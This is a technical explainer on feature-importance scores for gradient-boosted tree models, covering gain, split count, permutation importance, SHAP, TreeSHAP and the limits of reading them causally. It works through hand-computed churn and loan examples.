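# Feature importance in gradient-boosted tree models: explaining individual decisions and the limits on causal reading

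## What a boosted-tree model predicts, and what a cause is

A gradient-boosted tree model predicts an outcome by adding up the scores of many small decision trees. Companies use software such as XGBoost and LightGBM to train these models on records of past customers, then estimate how likely each current customer is to cancel, default or buy. Each column in those records, such as tenure, income or number of complaints, is a feature. A trained model often contains hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read, so analysts compute feature-importance scores, which measure how much each feature matters to the predictions. Marketing teams and lenders tend to read these scores as reasons for the outcome, so they call a high-ranking feature a "driver" of customer loss and soon try to fix it.

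That reading is sometimes right, but judging when requires some background on how the model computes a score and what people mean by a cause.

### One customer, three trees

A decision tree sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no splits into final groups called leaves. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe the usual way of growing a tree. The algorithm starts with all the customers together, tries every feature and every cut-off, and keeps the split that brings the predictions in the two new groups closest to the true outcomes. It then repeats the search inside each group, choosing each split without considering later ones. In a boosted model, each leaf holds a number rather than a label like "will leave", so the trees' predictions can be added together.

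Ana is an invented customer of an online shop, scored by a toy model with three trees. She joined two months ago, has complained, last ordered 45 days ago and gets generous cashback. The first tree splits customers at 12 months of tenure, then splits the newer ones by whether they have complained. Ana is new and has complained, so her leaf in this tree has a score of +0.9. A newcomer with no complaint would get +0.1, and anyone past a year would get −0.8. The other two trees have one split each.

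| Step | Ana's leaf | Score | Running total | Probability of leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tree 1 | under 12 months, has complained | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Tree 2 | no order for over 30 days | +0.5 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Tree 3 | generous cashback | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The running total is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of leaving. A total of 1.2 converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77, and a total of zero means even odds. The same step in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. The second tree's +0.5 raised Ana's probability by about nine points, but it would raise that of a customer very unlikely to leave, with a total of −3, by less than three (from 4.7% to 7.6%). Importance scores for these models are usually in log-odds, so they can't be read directly as percentages.

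XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* gives the formula for computing leaf scores from the model's errors. Suppose 40 past customers fall in Ana's first leaf and 30 of them left. Before any tree exists, the model gives everyone a 0.5 probability of leaving. That is 0.5 too low for each of the 30 who left and 0.5 too high for each of the 10 who stayed, so the errors add up to +10. XGBoost divides this by the sum of p(1−p) over the leaf, which is 40 × 0.25 = 10, plus a penalty that keeps scores small, here 1. The leaf's score is 10/11, or about 0.9.

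After the first tree, the model gives all 40 customers a 0.71 probability of leaving. That is 0.29 too low for the 30 who left and 0.71 too high for the 10 who stayed. The second tree trains on these errors, so the search favours a feature that separates the customers the first tree got wrong, in this case days since the last order. The third tree trains on the remaining error. Each new tree adds a correction and leaves the earlier trees unchanged.

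Real models take far smaller steps. Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026), in *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, trained an XGBoost model of 400 trees, each up to eight splits deep, on bookings at a car-wash service. They used a learning rate of 0.05, which cuts each tree's contribution to a twentieth.

This procedure adds a feature to a tree because splitting on it lowers the prediction error, and it does not test whether the feature causes the outcome. A feature may lower the error because it causes the outcome, because the two share a cause, or because it is an early symptom of the outcome.

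### Three meanings of "why"

The shop's manager might ask why Ana got 0.77. She could be asking which inputs moved the model's output, in which case the answer is that Ana's short tenure and complaint together added 0.9 to her total, while her cashback took 0.2 off. She could be asking how customers who leave differ from those who stay, and the answer might be that most past customers who left had joined recently. Or she could be asking what the shop could change to alter the outcome, for example whether Ana would order again if the shop refunded her tomorrow.

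Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) drew this distinction in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, which divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, meaning the prediction of what would happen under a different action. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the meanings of "important" by defining when a feature is unimportant. A feature is irrelevant to the model's function if changing its value never changes the output. It is statistically irrelevant if knowing its value gives no information about the outcome or, in a stricter version, no information beyond what the other features provide. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to any value does not change the outcome's distribution.

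These tests can disagree about the same column. If a table records tenure in both months and days, and a model puts half its weight on each, changing either column alone changes the output, so the model depends on both. But neither column adds information once the other is known. Raskutti and colleagues use a two-variable version of this case, which is common in company data because several columns often record nearly the same thing.

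An attribution credits part of one customer's prediction to one feature, while global importance is one score per feature for the whole model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "attribution" only in this sense and separates it from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of an outside intervention. A feature can be decisive for a few customers and still rank low globally because it hardly changes the score for everyone else. Reports commonly include both attributions and global importance. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) presents a global ranking alongside the case of one subscriber scored at 0.941. The usual measures are gain, which adds up the error reductions from a feature's splits, and SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features.

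### Causes, confounders, mediators and experiments

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a simulated software company whose subscribers renew more often if they report bugs. This pattern is useful for forecasting next year's revenue, but acting on it as if it were causal would mean getting customers to report more bugs, perhaps by releasing buggier software.

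The causal effect of reporting a bug on a subscriber is the difference between whether she would renew if she reported one and whether she would renew if she didn't. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), hold that data generally cannot reveal the effect on one individual. They turn to the average effect over a population, which can hide individual effects. In their example of 20 members of Zeus's family, ten would die after a heart transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant kills six people and saves six others. Similarly, a retention team may learn that an offer keeps customers on average, but not whether it would have kept Ana.

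A confounder influences both the feature and the outcome, which makes them move together. Here the confounder is how much the subscriber needs the product. People who depend on it use it more, run into more bugs, bother to report them, and renew. In an invented example, 500 subscribers have a high need and renew 90% of the time, 500 have a low need and renew 50% of the time, and reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. If 300 of the first group and 50 of the second report bugs, then 295 of the 350 reporters renew (84%), against 405 of the 650 others (62%). The 22-point gap comes entirely from the difference in need. If the data had a column for need, the model could use it and rely less on bug reports, but companies seldom have such a column.

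A mediator is something through which a feature acts. Heavier use exposes a subscriber to more bugs, and bugs put people off renewing, so bugs mediate part of the effect of use on renewal. Mediators cause the opposite error from confounders by making a real cause look as if it has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues give a simple case in which X determines M and M determines Y. Changing X changes Y, but X adds nothing to a prediction of Y that already uses M, so a good predictive model can leave X out.

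A randomised experiment lets chance decide who gets what. Suppose, unrealistically, that the company could make 500 subscribers drawn by lottery report a bug and stop the other 500 from doing so. Each group would be about half high-need and half low-need, each would renew at about 70%, and the gap would vanish. (In practice the company would randomise something it controls, such as a prominent "report a problem" button, and would learn the effect of the button.)

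Raskutti and colleagues prove the general point in two steps. First, among customers who received the value x, the recorded outcome is the one each would have under x. Second, because a lottery assigned the values, those customers do not differ systematically from everyone else in the outcomes they would have under x. So P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that somebody set X to x instead of only observing it. Association and causation then coincide, provided that every value of interest had some chance of being drawn. The proof does not cover tenure, complaints and usage, because a lottery never assigns them.

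A feature's importance can be very different from its effect on the outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared the two in small simulated worlds whose true effects they knew, scoring the features of a LightGBM model with TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for trees. A direct cause correctly got a high score, but so did a feature that was a result of the outcome, even though changing it would not affect the outcome. A cause that acted entirely through a mediator got a low score despite its large effect. A feature linked to the outcome only through a confounder correctly got a low score, but in that case the confounder was one of the model's inputs.

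The scores can still hint at causal effects. In larger batches of simulated tables, 500 for each of eight settings, SHAP importance had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.64 with the true effects. But the plain correlation between feature and outcome did at least as well in every setting, so SHAP had no advantage as a guide to causal effects.

Columns that record a result of the outcome, such as "called the cancellation line", can slip into customer data. Flaxman and colleagues imitated this by taking records from a real e-mail marketing experiment and adding a noisy copy of the outcome, which was whether the customer visited the website. The model's predictions became almost perfect, and TreeSHAP ranked the copy first. Their own causal method, FADO, also gave the copy a large effect. Such a column can be hard for an algorithm to spot from the table alone, but an employee who knows when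 each field gets filled in can often spot it at once.

### What a churn-driver report contains

Churn means customers leaving. In a representative study, *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention*, Ekanayake and De Alwis (2025) started with 5,630 customers of an e-commerce company and kept 4,807 after cleaning the data. They compared five models and chose XGBoost, which identified 95% of the customers who left; about 85% of the customers it flagged did leave. They then computed SHAP values for every customer and ranked the features by average absolute value, so that positive and negative values would not cancel. Tenure, complaints, number of addresses and cashback stood out. Long tenure and high cashback lowered the predicted risk, and a complaint raised it.

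This ranking shows which inputs moved the model's output. Because the model predicts well, the ranking is also a fair guide to what set leavers apart at that company, though an incomplete one, since a model can rely on one of two near-duplicate columns and make little use of the other. But Ekanayake and De Alwis want it to identify causes. In their abstract, they criticize black-box models for failing to show "what actually causes attrition", and from the SHAP plot they conclude that "prioritizing complaint handling should yield immediate results".

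The advice may well be good, but the scores are not evidence for it. The complaint column records whether a customer complained, not how quickly or how well the company responded. If late parcels make people both complain and leave, a politer reply may change little. If the company hid its complaints form, predicted risk would fall, but no more customers would stay. Cashback has a similar problem, because it presumably builds up with spending, and people who spend a lot were probably going to stay anyway.

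The car-wash study has more data, 401,164 bookings by 101,765 customers, and a harder test. The model's accuracy was 87.6% on 2024 data and 83% on bookings from the following summer. Its highest-ranked features by gain are the recent trend in bookings, the weekend success rate and the total number of bookings. Mufti and colleagues call such features churn drivers. But they define churn as making no booking for 30 days, so a falling number of bookings is closer to the first stage of leaving than to a reason for it. They also treat the agreement between gain and SHAP as confirmation of the drivers, but both measures describe the same fitted model and would also agree about a confounded feature.

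A company could test whether better complaint handling keeps customers by giving it to a random half of the people who complain and comparing how many in each half are still buying a few months later. Neither study included such a test.

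## Two small trees: importance scores worked out by hand

Gain and SHAP values agreed about the top features in the car-wash study, but they can disagree about a tree with only three splits, which is small enough to check by hand. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares the common importance scores on two such trees, which score disease risk from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. Here the numbers are the same, but fever becomes "monthly contract", cough becomes "complaint", and the output becomes a churn score. A higher score means a customer is more likely to leave. Each row contains a quarter of the customers.

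| Customer | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly contract and complaint | 80 | 90 |
| Monthly contract only | 0 | 0 |
| Complaint only | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 25 |

Model A splits on contract first, then on complaint. Model B splits on complaint first, then on contract. B's scores are A's scores plus 10 points for anyone who has complained. So complaint has a bigger effect on the score in B than in A, while contract has the same effect in both. Under a sensible importance measure, complaint should be more important in B than in A, or at least no less important.

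### Dividing one customer's score

Model A predicts 80 for a customer with a monthly contract and a complaint. Its average prediction is 20, which leaves 60 points to explain. Suppose we learn her features one at a time. Before we know either, the best guess is the average, 20. Half of the customers on monthly contracts have complained, so learning about her contract moves the guess to 40, and learning about the complaint then moves it to 80. In this order, contract adds 20 points and complaint adds 40. In the other order, complaint adds 20 and contract adds 40. We have no reason to prefer either order, so the SHAP value is the average over both, which gives each feature 30 points.

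Model B has 65 points to explain, and the two orders no longer mirror each other.

| Order in Model B | Contract adds | Complaint adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract first (25 → 45 → 90) | 20 | 45 |
| Complaint first (25 → 50 → 90) | 40 | 25 |
| Average, the SHAP value | 30 | 35 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the general formula in 1953, as a way to divide a group's profit among its members. For feature i it reads:

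φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the weight of S, which is the fraction of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in expected score when feature i becomes known after the features in S. With two features, each possible S has a weight of ½, as in the table. With three, the empty set has a weight of ⅓, each single feature ⅙, and the pair ⅓.

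Computing f(S) requires a rule for filling in the hidden features. The two features in these trees are unrelated, so the usual rules give the same result. The next section covers correlated features, for which the rules give different results.

Lundberg and Lee showed in earlier work that, once f is chosen, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. Local accuracy requires the attributions plus the average to add up to the customer's score. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never changes f(S). Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set S, its attribution does not fall.

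The two trees are a test of consistency. For this customer, complaint adds 20 or 40 points in Model A, depending on the order, and 25 or 45 in Model B. Its SHAP value accordingly rises from 30 to 35. Contract adds 20 or 40 in both models and stays at 30. (Complaint gains only 5 points from a 10-point bonus because half of all customers have complained, so the average already contains half the bonus.)

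### One order instead of all of them

An older way to divide a score comes from a 2014 blog post by Ando Saabas. It credits each change in the average along the customer's path to the feature used at that split. In Model A the average rises from 20 to 40 at the contract split and then to 80 at the complaint split, so contract gets 20 and complaint gets 40. In Model B it rises from 25 to 50 at the complaint split and then to 90 at the contract split, so complaint gets 25 and contract gets 40.

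Complaint's credit has dropped from 40 to 25, although Model B relies on complaints more. The Saabas method is the Shapley calculation done with a single order, the one in which the tree splits, and these two trees split in opposite orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) reported in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* that XGBoost used the Saabas method at the time for its built-in explanations of single predictions.

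The distortion grows with depth. Consider a tree that gives 80 to customers with three particular features and 0 to everyone else, where half of all customers have each feature, independently. For a customer with all three, the average starts at 10 and rises to 20, 40 and 80 as the tree checks each feature. The three features play identical roles, but the Saabas method credits 10 points to the one at the top, 20 to the next and 40 to the last. SHAP gives each about 23. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that giving too little credit to the top feature is awkward because the search for splits tends to put the strongest feature there.

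Adding trees helps, since different trees split on features in different orders. For yes-or-no features, the same paper proves that Saabas values converge to SHAP values over an infinite collection of fully grown trees with random splits. A boosted model is far from meeting those conditions, because it has a limited number of shallow trees with greedily chosen splits.

To see whether people would consider an even split of Model A's 60 points fair, Lundberg, Erion and Lee surveyed 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, without selecting for expertise in machine learning. The participants saw Model A's tree as a score for disease risk. They learned that a person with both fever and cough had gone from a risk of 20 to 80, and they divided the 60-point rise between the symptoms however they liked. The most popular answer was 30 and 30. A smaller group gave more to fever,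 which the tree splits on first, and a still smaller group gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

That is modest support, because Model A treats its two features symmetrically, which makes an even split the easy answer, and the study left out Model B, where the features differ. A broader follow-up in the 2019 paper asked 33 people to divide the score in 12 cases, built from four small trees and three patients. Some trees added points only for a combination of symptoms. None used headache, though participants could still assign part of the score to it. SHAP matched the consensus answer in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method clearly differed from it in several of the cases that involved combinations. Both studies tested how people divide credit on trees they can see in full, not whether they understand a SHAP chart of a model with 400 trees.

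### Gain, split count and cover

Gain is the total error reduction from a feature's splits, so calculating it also requires the customers' true outcomes. We assume, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee do, that these match the tree's predictions exactly. Before any split, Model A predicts 20 for everyone. One customer in four is 60 points off and the other three are 20 off, so the mean squared error is (3600 + 3 × 400)/4 = 1200. After the contract split, the error is zero for customers without a monthly contract, while customers with one are all 40 points away from their average of 40. The overall error is now 800, so contract's gain is 400. The complaint split removes the remaining 800, which is 67% of the total.

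In Model B the error starts at 1425. The complaint split reduces it to 800, a gain of 625, and splitting on contract removes the remaining 800. Complaint's share is now 44%. Gain has the same flaw as the Saabas method, because the credit for a split depends on what the tree has already split on. In these trees, the last feature gets all the credit for the interaction between the two.

XGBoost's tutorial on boosted trees gives its version of the gain from one split:

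Gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

G is the sum of the errors and H is the sum of p(1−p), each calculated separately for the left and right groups. Both sums and the penalty λ are defined as in the leaf's score, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. For squared error, H is the number of customers in the group.

In Ana's first tree, from the previous section, her leaf held 40 newcomers who had complained, with errors adding up to 10 and an H of 10. Suppose there were also 76 newcomers without a complaint, 40 of whom left, so their errors add up to 2 and their H is 19. With λ at 1 and γ at 0, the complaint split has a gain of ½ [100/11 + 4/20 − 144/30], or about 2.2. The total gain for complaint is this 2.2 plus its gains in all later trees.

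XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five built-in importance types. "Weight" is the number of times the model splits on a feature. "Gain" is the average gain from those splits, and "total_gain" is the sum. "Cover" is the average size, measured by H, of the groups those splits divide, and "total_cover" is the sum. The table gives all five for the two trees, along with two other global scores: the mean absolute SHAP value, and permutation importance, which is calculated by shuffling a column.

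| Global score | Contract in A | Complaint in A | Contract in B | Complaint in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Average gain | 400 | 400 | 400 | 625 |
| Total cover (share of customers) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average cover (share of customers) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Permutation importance | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 2050 |
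| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Split count and total gain both give complaint a lower score in Model B. Total cover scores are the same in both models, and average cover depends only on which feature is at the top of the tree.

Average gain looks right here only because each tree happens to have a split that separates customers who all score 0. In the original trees these leaves differed by tiny amounts, which the drawings round to 0. The useless split halves the average gain of whichever feature is lower in the tree. Without it, average gain would equal total gain, and complaint would again fall from 800 to 625.

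Which of these scores a user sees by default depends on the interface. In XGBoost's native interface, get_score returns the split count. The wrapper that imitates scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, reports average gain, rescaled to add up to 1. For Model B, the split count ranks contract first and average gain ranks complaint first, so two analysts relying on different defaults could disagree about the main "driver" of the same model. Readers can't tell which score a chart shows if it is labelled only "XGBoost feature importance".

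The mean absolute SHAP value averages the size of a feature's attributions over all four kinds of customer. In Model B, complaint gets 35 for the customer with both features, −35 for the one with only a contract, 15 for the one with only a complaint and −15 for the one with neither, so its average size is 25. The same calculation for contract gives (30 + 10 + 30 + 10)/4 = 20. In Model A, both features average 20.

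### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is calculated without looking inside the model. An analyst takes a set of customers with known outcomes, preferably ones the model was not trained on, and shuffles one column so that each customer gets somebody else's value. The analyst then measures how much the model's error rises. If the model does not use that feature, the error does not change.

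In Model B, shuffling the complaint column gives each customer the wrong complaint value half the time. For customers on a monthly contract, the wrong value changes the model's score by 90, which adds 90²/2 = 4050 to the expected squared error. For the rest it changes the score by 10, which adds 50, so the average increase is 2050. Shuffling contract adds 3200 for customers who complained and nothing for the others, an average of 1600. In Model A both features have an importance of 1600, so complaint's importance rises from Model A to Model B, which is the right direction.

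Shuffling a column can produce customers who could not exist, such as one who joined last month and has placed 200 orders. When two columns record nearly the same thing, both may look unimportant, because the model can partly rely on the intact one while the other is shuffled.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee tested whether the choice of score matters on a realistic model. They trained XGBoost on 11,712 tweets about airlines, with 1,686 words as features, to predict how positive each tweet was. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they took the word that, according to a given method, contributed most to a negative score, replaced its value with the value from a random tweet, and recorded how far the score rose. Replacing the words chosen with SHAP raised the score more than replacing those chosen with the Saabas method or with global rankings by gain, split count and permutation. The comparison with the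 Saabas method is fairer, because each global ranking gives only one top word for the whole dataset.

### Columns with many values

Another weakness of split-based scores is that they tend to favor features with more places to split. This doesn't appear in the two trees because both of their features are yes-or-no. A column of account balances for 1,000 customers can be split in up to 999 places, while a yes-or-no column can be split in only one. The search tries every split and keeps the best. If neither column is related to the outcome, the best split on account balance will still usually score higher by chance than the single split on the yes-or-no column.

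Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, prove this for ordinary decision trees. When no feature carries any information, the probability that the first split uses a continuous column approaches 1 as the data grow. They also work out a case in which the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a yes-or-no feature and random noise, each with the same variance. The two features should get equal shares of the gain, but in fully grown trees the shares approach ⅔ for the continuous feature and ⅓ for the yes-or-no feature. A tree can split on the yes-or-no feature only once on the way to any leaf, so all later splits have to use the continuous feature. Those splits mostly fit noise, but their gain still counts toward the continuous feature's share.

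Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to every yes-or-no value, which gives that column as many places to split as the other. The shares then become ½ each. In simulations with random forests, which average many deep trees, the remedy raised the chance that a relevant feature outranks an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest setting. It barely changed the rankings from XGBoost, perhaps because boosted trees usually stop after a few levels and so fit less noise.

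Boosted models can show this bias too. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) gives a three-column example in which gain ranked two columns unrelated to the outcome, one with six categories and one continuous, above a yes-or-no column. In churn data the same bias would favour columns like account balance or days since last login over flags like "has complained".

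SHAP values don't fix this. If a model has split on noise, its output depends on the noise, and SHAP correctly attributes part of the output to it. Computing permutation importance on customers the model wasn't trained on is a better check, because shuffling a useless column there shouldn't make the predictions worse on average.

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a few imaginary customers with unknown outcomes to the leaves of single trees and random forests, then compute how far each SHAP value could move. If one such customer joins a leaf where 20 of 60 customers left, the leaf's rate stays between 20/61 and 21/61. In a leaf where one of three left, the rate could be anywhere from ¼ to ½. SHAP values that depend heavily on tiny leaves therefore get wide intervals, which the method uses to discount uninformative features.

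### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every set

The Shapley formula is easy to compute with two features, but with M features there are 2^M sets S, and each one needs its own f(S). For one tree, the direct method computes f(S) by walking down from the top. At a split on a known feature, it follows the customer's branch. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training customers that went each way. One walk can visit all L leaves, so a model of T trees needs on the order of T × L × 2^M steps, written O(TL2^M). With 100 features, 2^M is about 10^30.

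TreeSHAP gets the same answer by sending all the sets down the tree together. Lundberg, Erion and Lee describe it as a recursion that carries a small record along each branch:

1. For every feature the branch has split on so far, the record holds two numbers. One is the share of training customers that take this branch, which applies to sets where the feature is hidden. The other is 1 if the customer's own value leads down this branch and 0 if it doesn't, which applies to sets where the feature is known.
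2. The record also holds the total weight of the sets of each size that reach this point. A single combined total would not be enough, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on the size of the set.
3. At each new split, a step called "extend" adds the feature and updates the totals. If the branch has already split on that feature, a step called "unwind" first takes out the old entry, so that no feature counts twice.
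4. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature on the path in turn and adds up the remaining weights. It multiplies this sum by the feature's own-value number minus its share, and by the leaf's score. The result goes into that feature's SHAP value.

Model B has only two nonzero leaves, so the calculation is short. Both features on the path to the 90 leaf have a share of ½ and an own-value number of 1. With complaint unwound, there are two sets to consider. In one, contract is hidden and the set reaches the leaf with a share of ½. In the other, contract is known and the set reaches the leaf fully. Each set has a weight of ½, so the sum is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. Complaint gets ¾ × (1 − ½) × 90 = 33.75 from this leaf, and so does contract.

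The customer's contract value leads away from the 10 leaf, so contract's own-value number on that path is 0. Complaint gets ¼ × (1 − ½) × 10 = 1.25 and contract gets ¾ × (0 − ½) × 10 = −3.75. The totals are 35 for complaint and 30 for contract, the same as before.

The algorithm saves time because the record is short. A feature that the path never splits on has no influence on whether the customer reaches that leaf, so the algorithm can ignore it there. A path in a tree of depth D has at most D features. At each leaf, TreeSHAP unwinds up to D features, each in up to D steps, which makes up to D² steps per leaf and O(TLD²) for the model. At depth 10, the factor of 10^30 becomes 100. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so the algorithm can handle one tree at a time. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10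 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

This version of TreeSHAP uses the customer counts stored in the tree. A second version fills in hidden features from background data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated. The second version used to be very slow on large datasets because it compared every customer with every background customer.

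*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) speeds up this calculation with an algorithm called WOODELF, which turns each leaf into a logical condition. In the paper's example, a path leads to a leaf with a score of 4 only if the person's age is known and her blood sugar is hidden, so that the background person's value is used instead. The Shapley value of such a condition has a simple formula, which here gives age +2 and blood sugar −2. People who answer the tests on a path in the same way produce the same conditions, and a path with six tests allows only 64 patterns of answers. WOODELF therefore counts the background people with each pattern instead of comparing people in pairs.

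In a test on about 3 million rows, with nearly 5 million rows of background data and a model of 100 trees, WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. A method from 2023 took 44 minutes, and the standard SHAP package would have needed an estimated eight years.

The version that uses the tree's own counts has also become faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the tracking of set sizes with an average over eight fixed points. On 12 XGBoost models, it ran between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP. It also avoids a build-up of rounding errors that makes TreeSHAP unreliable in trees more than 32 levels deep, though few churn models are nearly that deep. The developers have merged it into XGBoost's code for the release after version 3.2.0.

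### Credit that belongs to a pair

A SHAP value combines a feature's effect on its own with its effect in combination with other features. SHAP interaction values separate the two. With two features, the joint effect is f(both) − f(contract) − f(complaint) + f(neither known). In Model A that is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, and in Model B it is 90 − 45 − 50 + 25 = 20. Each feature's SHAP value includes half of this joint effect, or 10 points, in both models. The rest is the main effect, which is 20 for each feature in Model A, and 20 for contract and 25 for complaint in Model B. This correctly attributes the difference between the two models to complaint's main effect.

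With more features, the calculation averages the joint effect over the sets of other known features. TreeSHAP can do this by running twice for each feature, once with the feature always known and once with it always hidden, which increases the running time by a factor of M, to O(TMLD²). Lundberg, Erion and Lee used it on a model that predicted the risk of death, trained on the health records of 9,932 Americans. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, a difference that a single bar for blood pressure would not show.

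The interaction also makes a SHAP value a poor guide to how the score would change if a feature changed. In Model B, complaint has a SHAP value of 35, but the customer's score would drop from 90 to 0 if she had no complaint. Contract has a SHAP value of 30, but her score would drop by 80 if she had an annual contract instead. The two drops add up to 170 points, on a score of 90, because most of the score depends on both features and disappears when either one changes. The SHAP values must add up to 65, the difference between her score and the average customer's.

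## One loan application, two SHAP explanations

The features of loan applicants tend to be correlated, unlike contract and complaint in the toy trees. Whether job loss appears in an applicant's explanation at all can therefore depend on the rule for filling in hidden features.

An invented lender records two yes-or-no features for each applicant, missed payments and job loss. Its model ignores job loss and gives a risk score of 1 to anyone who has missed payments and 0 to everyone else. In the records, half of the applicants have both features and the other half have neither. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same case with unnamed variables.

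Maria has lost her job and missed payments. Her score is 1 and the average is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features. The Shapley formula requires an expected score for each set of known features.

| Known features | Expected score, conditional SHAP | Expected score, marginal SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 |
| Job loss | 1 | 0.5 |
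| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional SHAP fills in a hidden feature with values that usually go with the known ones. Everyone in the records who lost a job also missed payments, so knowing about the job loss is enough to expect a score of 1. Whichever of the two features comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

Marginal SHAP fills in a hidden feature from the background data, here all applicants, and ignores correlations between features. When only the job loss is known, half of the filled-in values for missed payments are "yes" and half are "no", so the expected score stays at 0.5. Whichever feature is revealed first, job loss adds 0 and missed payments adds 0.5, so these are their SHAP values.

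In the Shapley formula, conditional SHAP uses f(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average score of people who share the applicant's known values. Marginal SHAP uses f(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average score when the applicant's known values are combined with other people's values for the remaining features. In general, the two agree only when the features are independent.

The marginal values match the model, which never uses job loss. But the training algorithm could as easily have produced a model that uses job loss and ignores missed payments, because the two columns are identical in the records. That model would give every applicant in the records the same score, but Maria's marginal SHAP values would swap and her conditional values would stay at 0.25 each.

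In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. They argue that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They support this with two experiments, one for each version.

### Lowering the predicted risk of loan applicants

The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on the log-odds scale, to predict whether an applicant would default. The features included the number of open bank accounts, age and the amount requested. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, using each version of SHAP in turn. They then cumulatively set up to ten features to their averages across the data, starting with the top-ranked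 one, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each change.

The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking. They show the size of the falls only in a plot. The falls varied widely because an applicant who is already close to average or at low risk has little to gain.

This result follows largely from algebra. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's weight, x_i is the applicant's value and μ_i is the average. This is how far the log-odds fall when feature i moves to its average. Changing the features that raise the risk most first therefore lowers the prediction as fast as any order can. The experiment shows that on real loan data the conditional ranking was different enough to do much worse. It doesn't show that marginal SHAP would do as well on boosted trees, where the effect of changing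 one feature can depend on the others, as it did in Model B.

Chen and colleagues lowered only the model's prediction by editing rows in a table, and none of the applicants did anything differently. Nobody can change their age to the average, and the experiment did not test whether applicants with edited records would have repaid more often. If the lender deleted the missed payments from Maria's file, her score would drop from 1 to 0, but she would still have no job and be no more able to repay.

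In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus random noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also credits genes that the lasso dropped. Marginal SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net instead, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

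The simulated response had no causes outside the table, so no hidden confounder could make a gene look important. Customer data may leave out some causes, so a hidden confounder could make a feature look important.

### What "interventional" means

SHAP's original definition was conditional, but the software computed marginal SHAP as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version was the right quantity, and that attempts to improve it by estimating the conditional version made it worse.

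Part of their case is Maria's SHAP value of 0.25 for job loss. The missingness condition allows this value because, in the conditional column, learning about the job loss raises the expected score. But a reader of the explanation cares about whether the model uses the feature, and the missingness condition doesn't address that.

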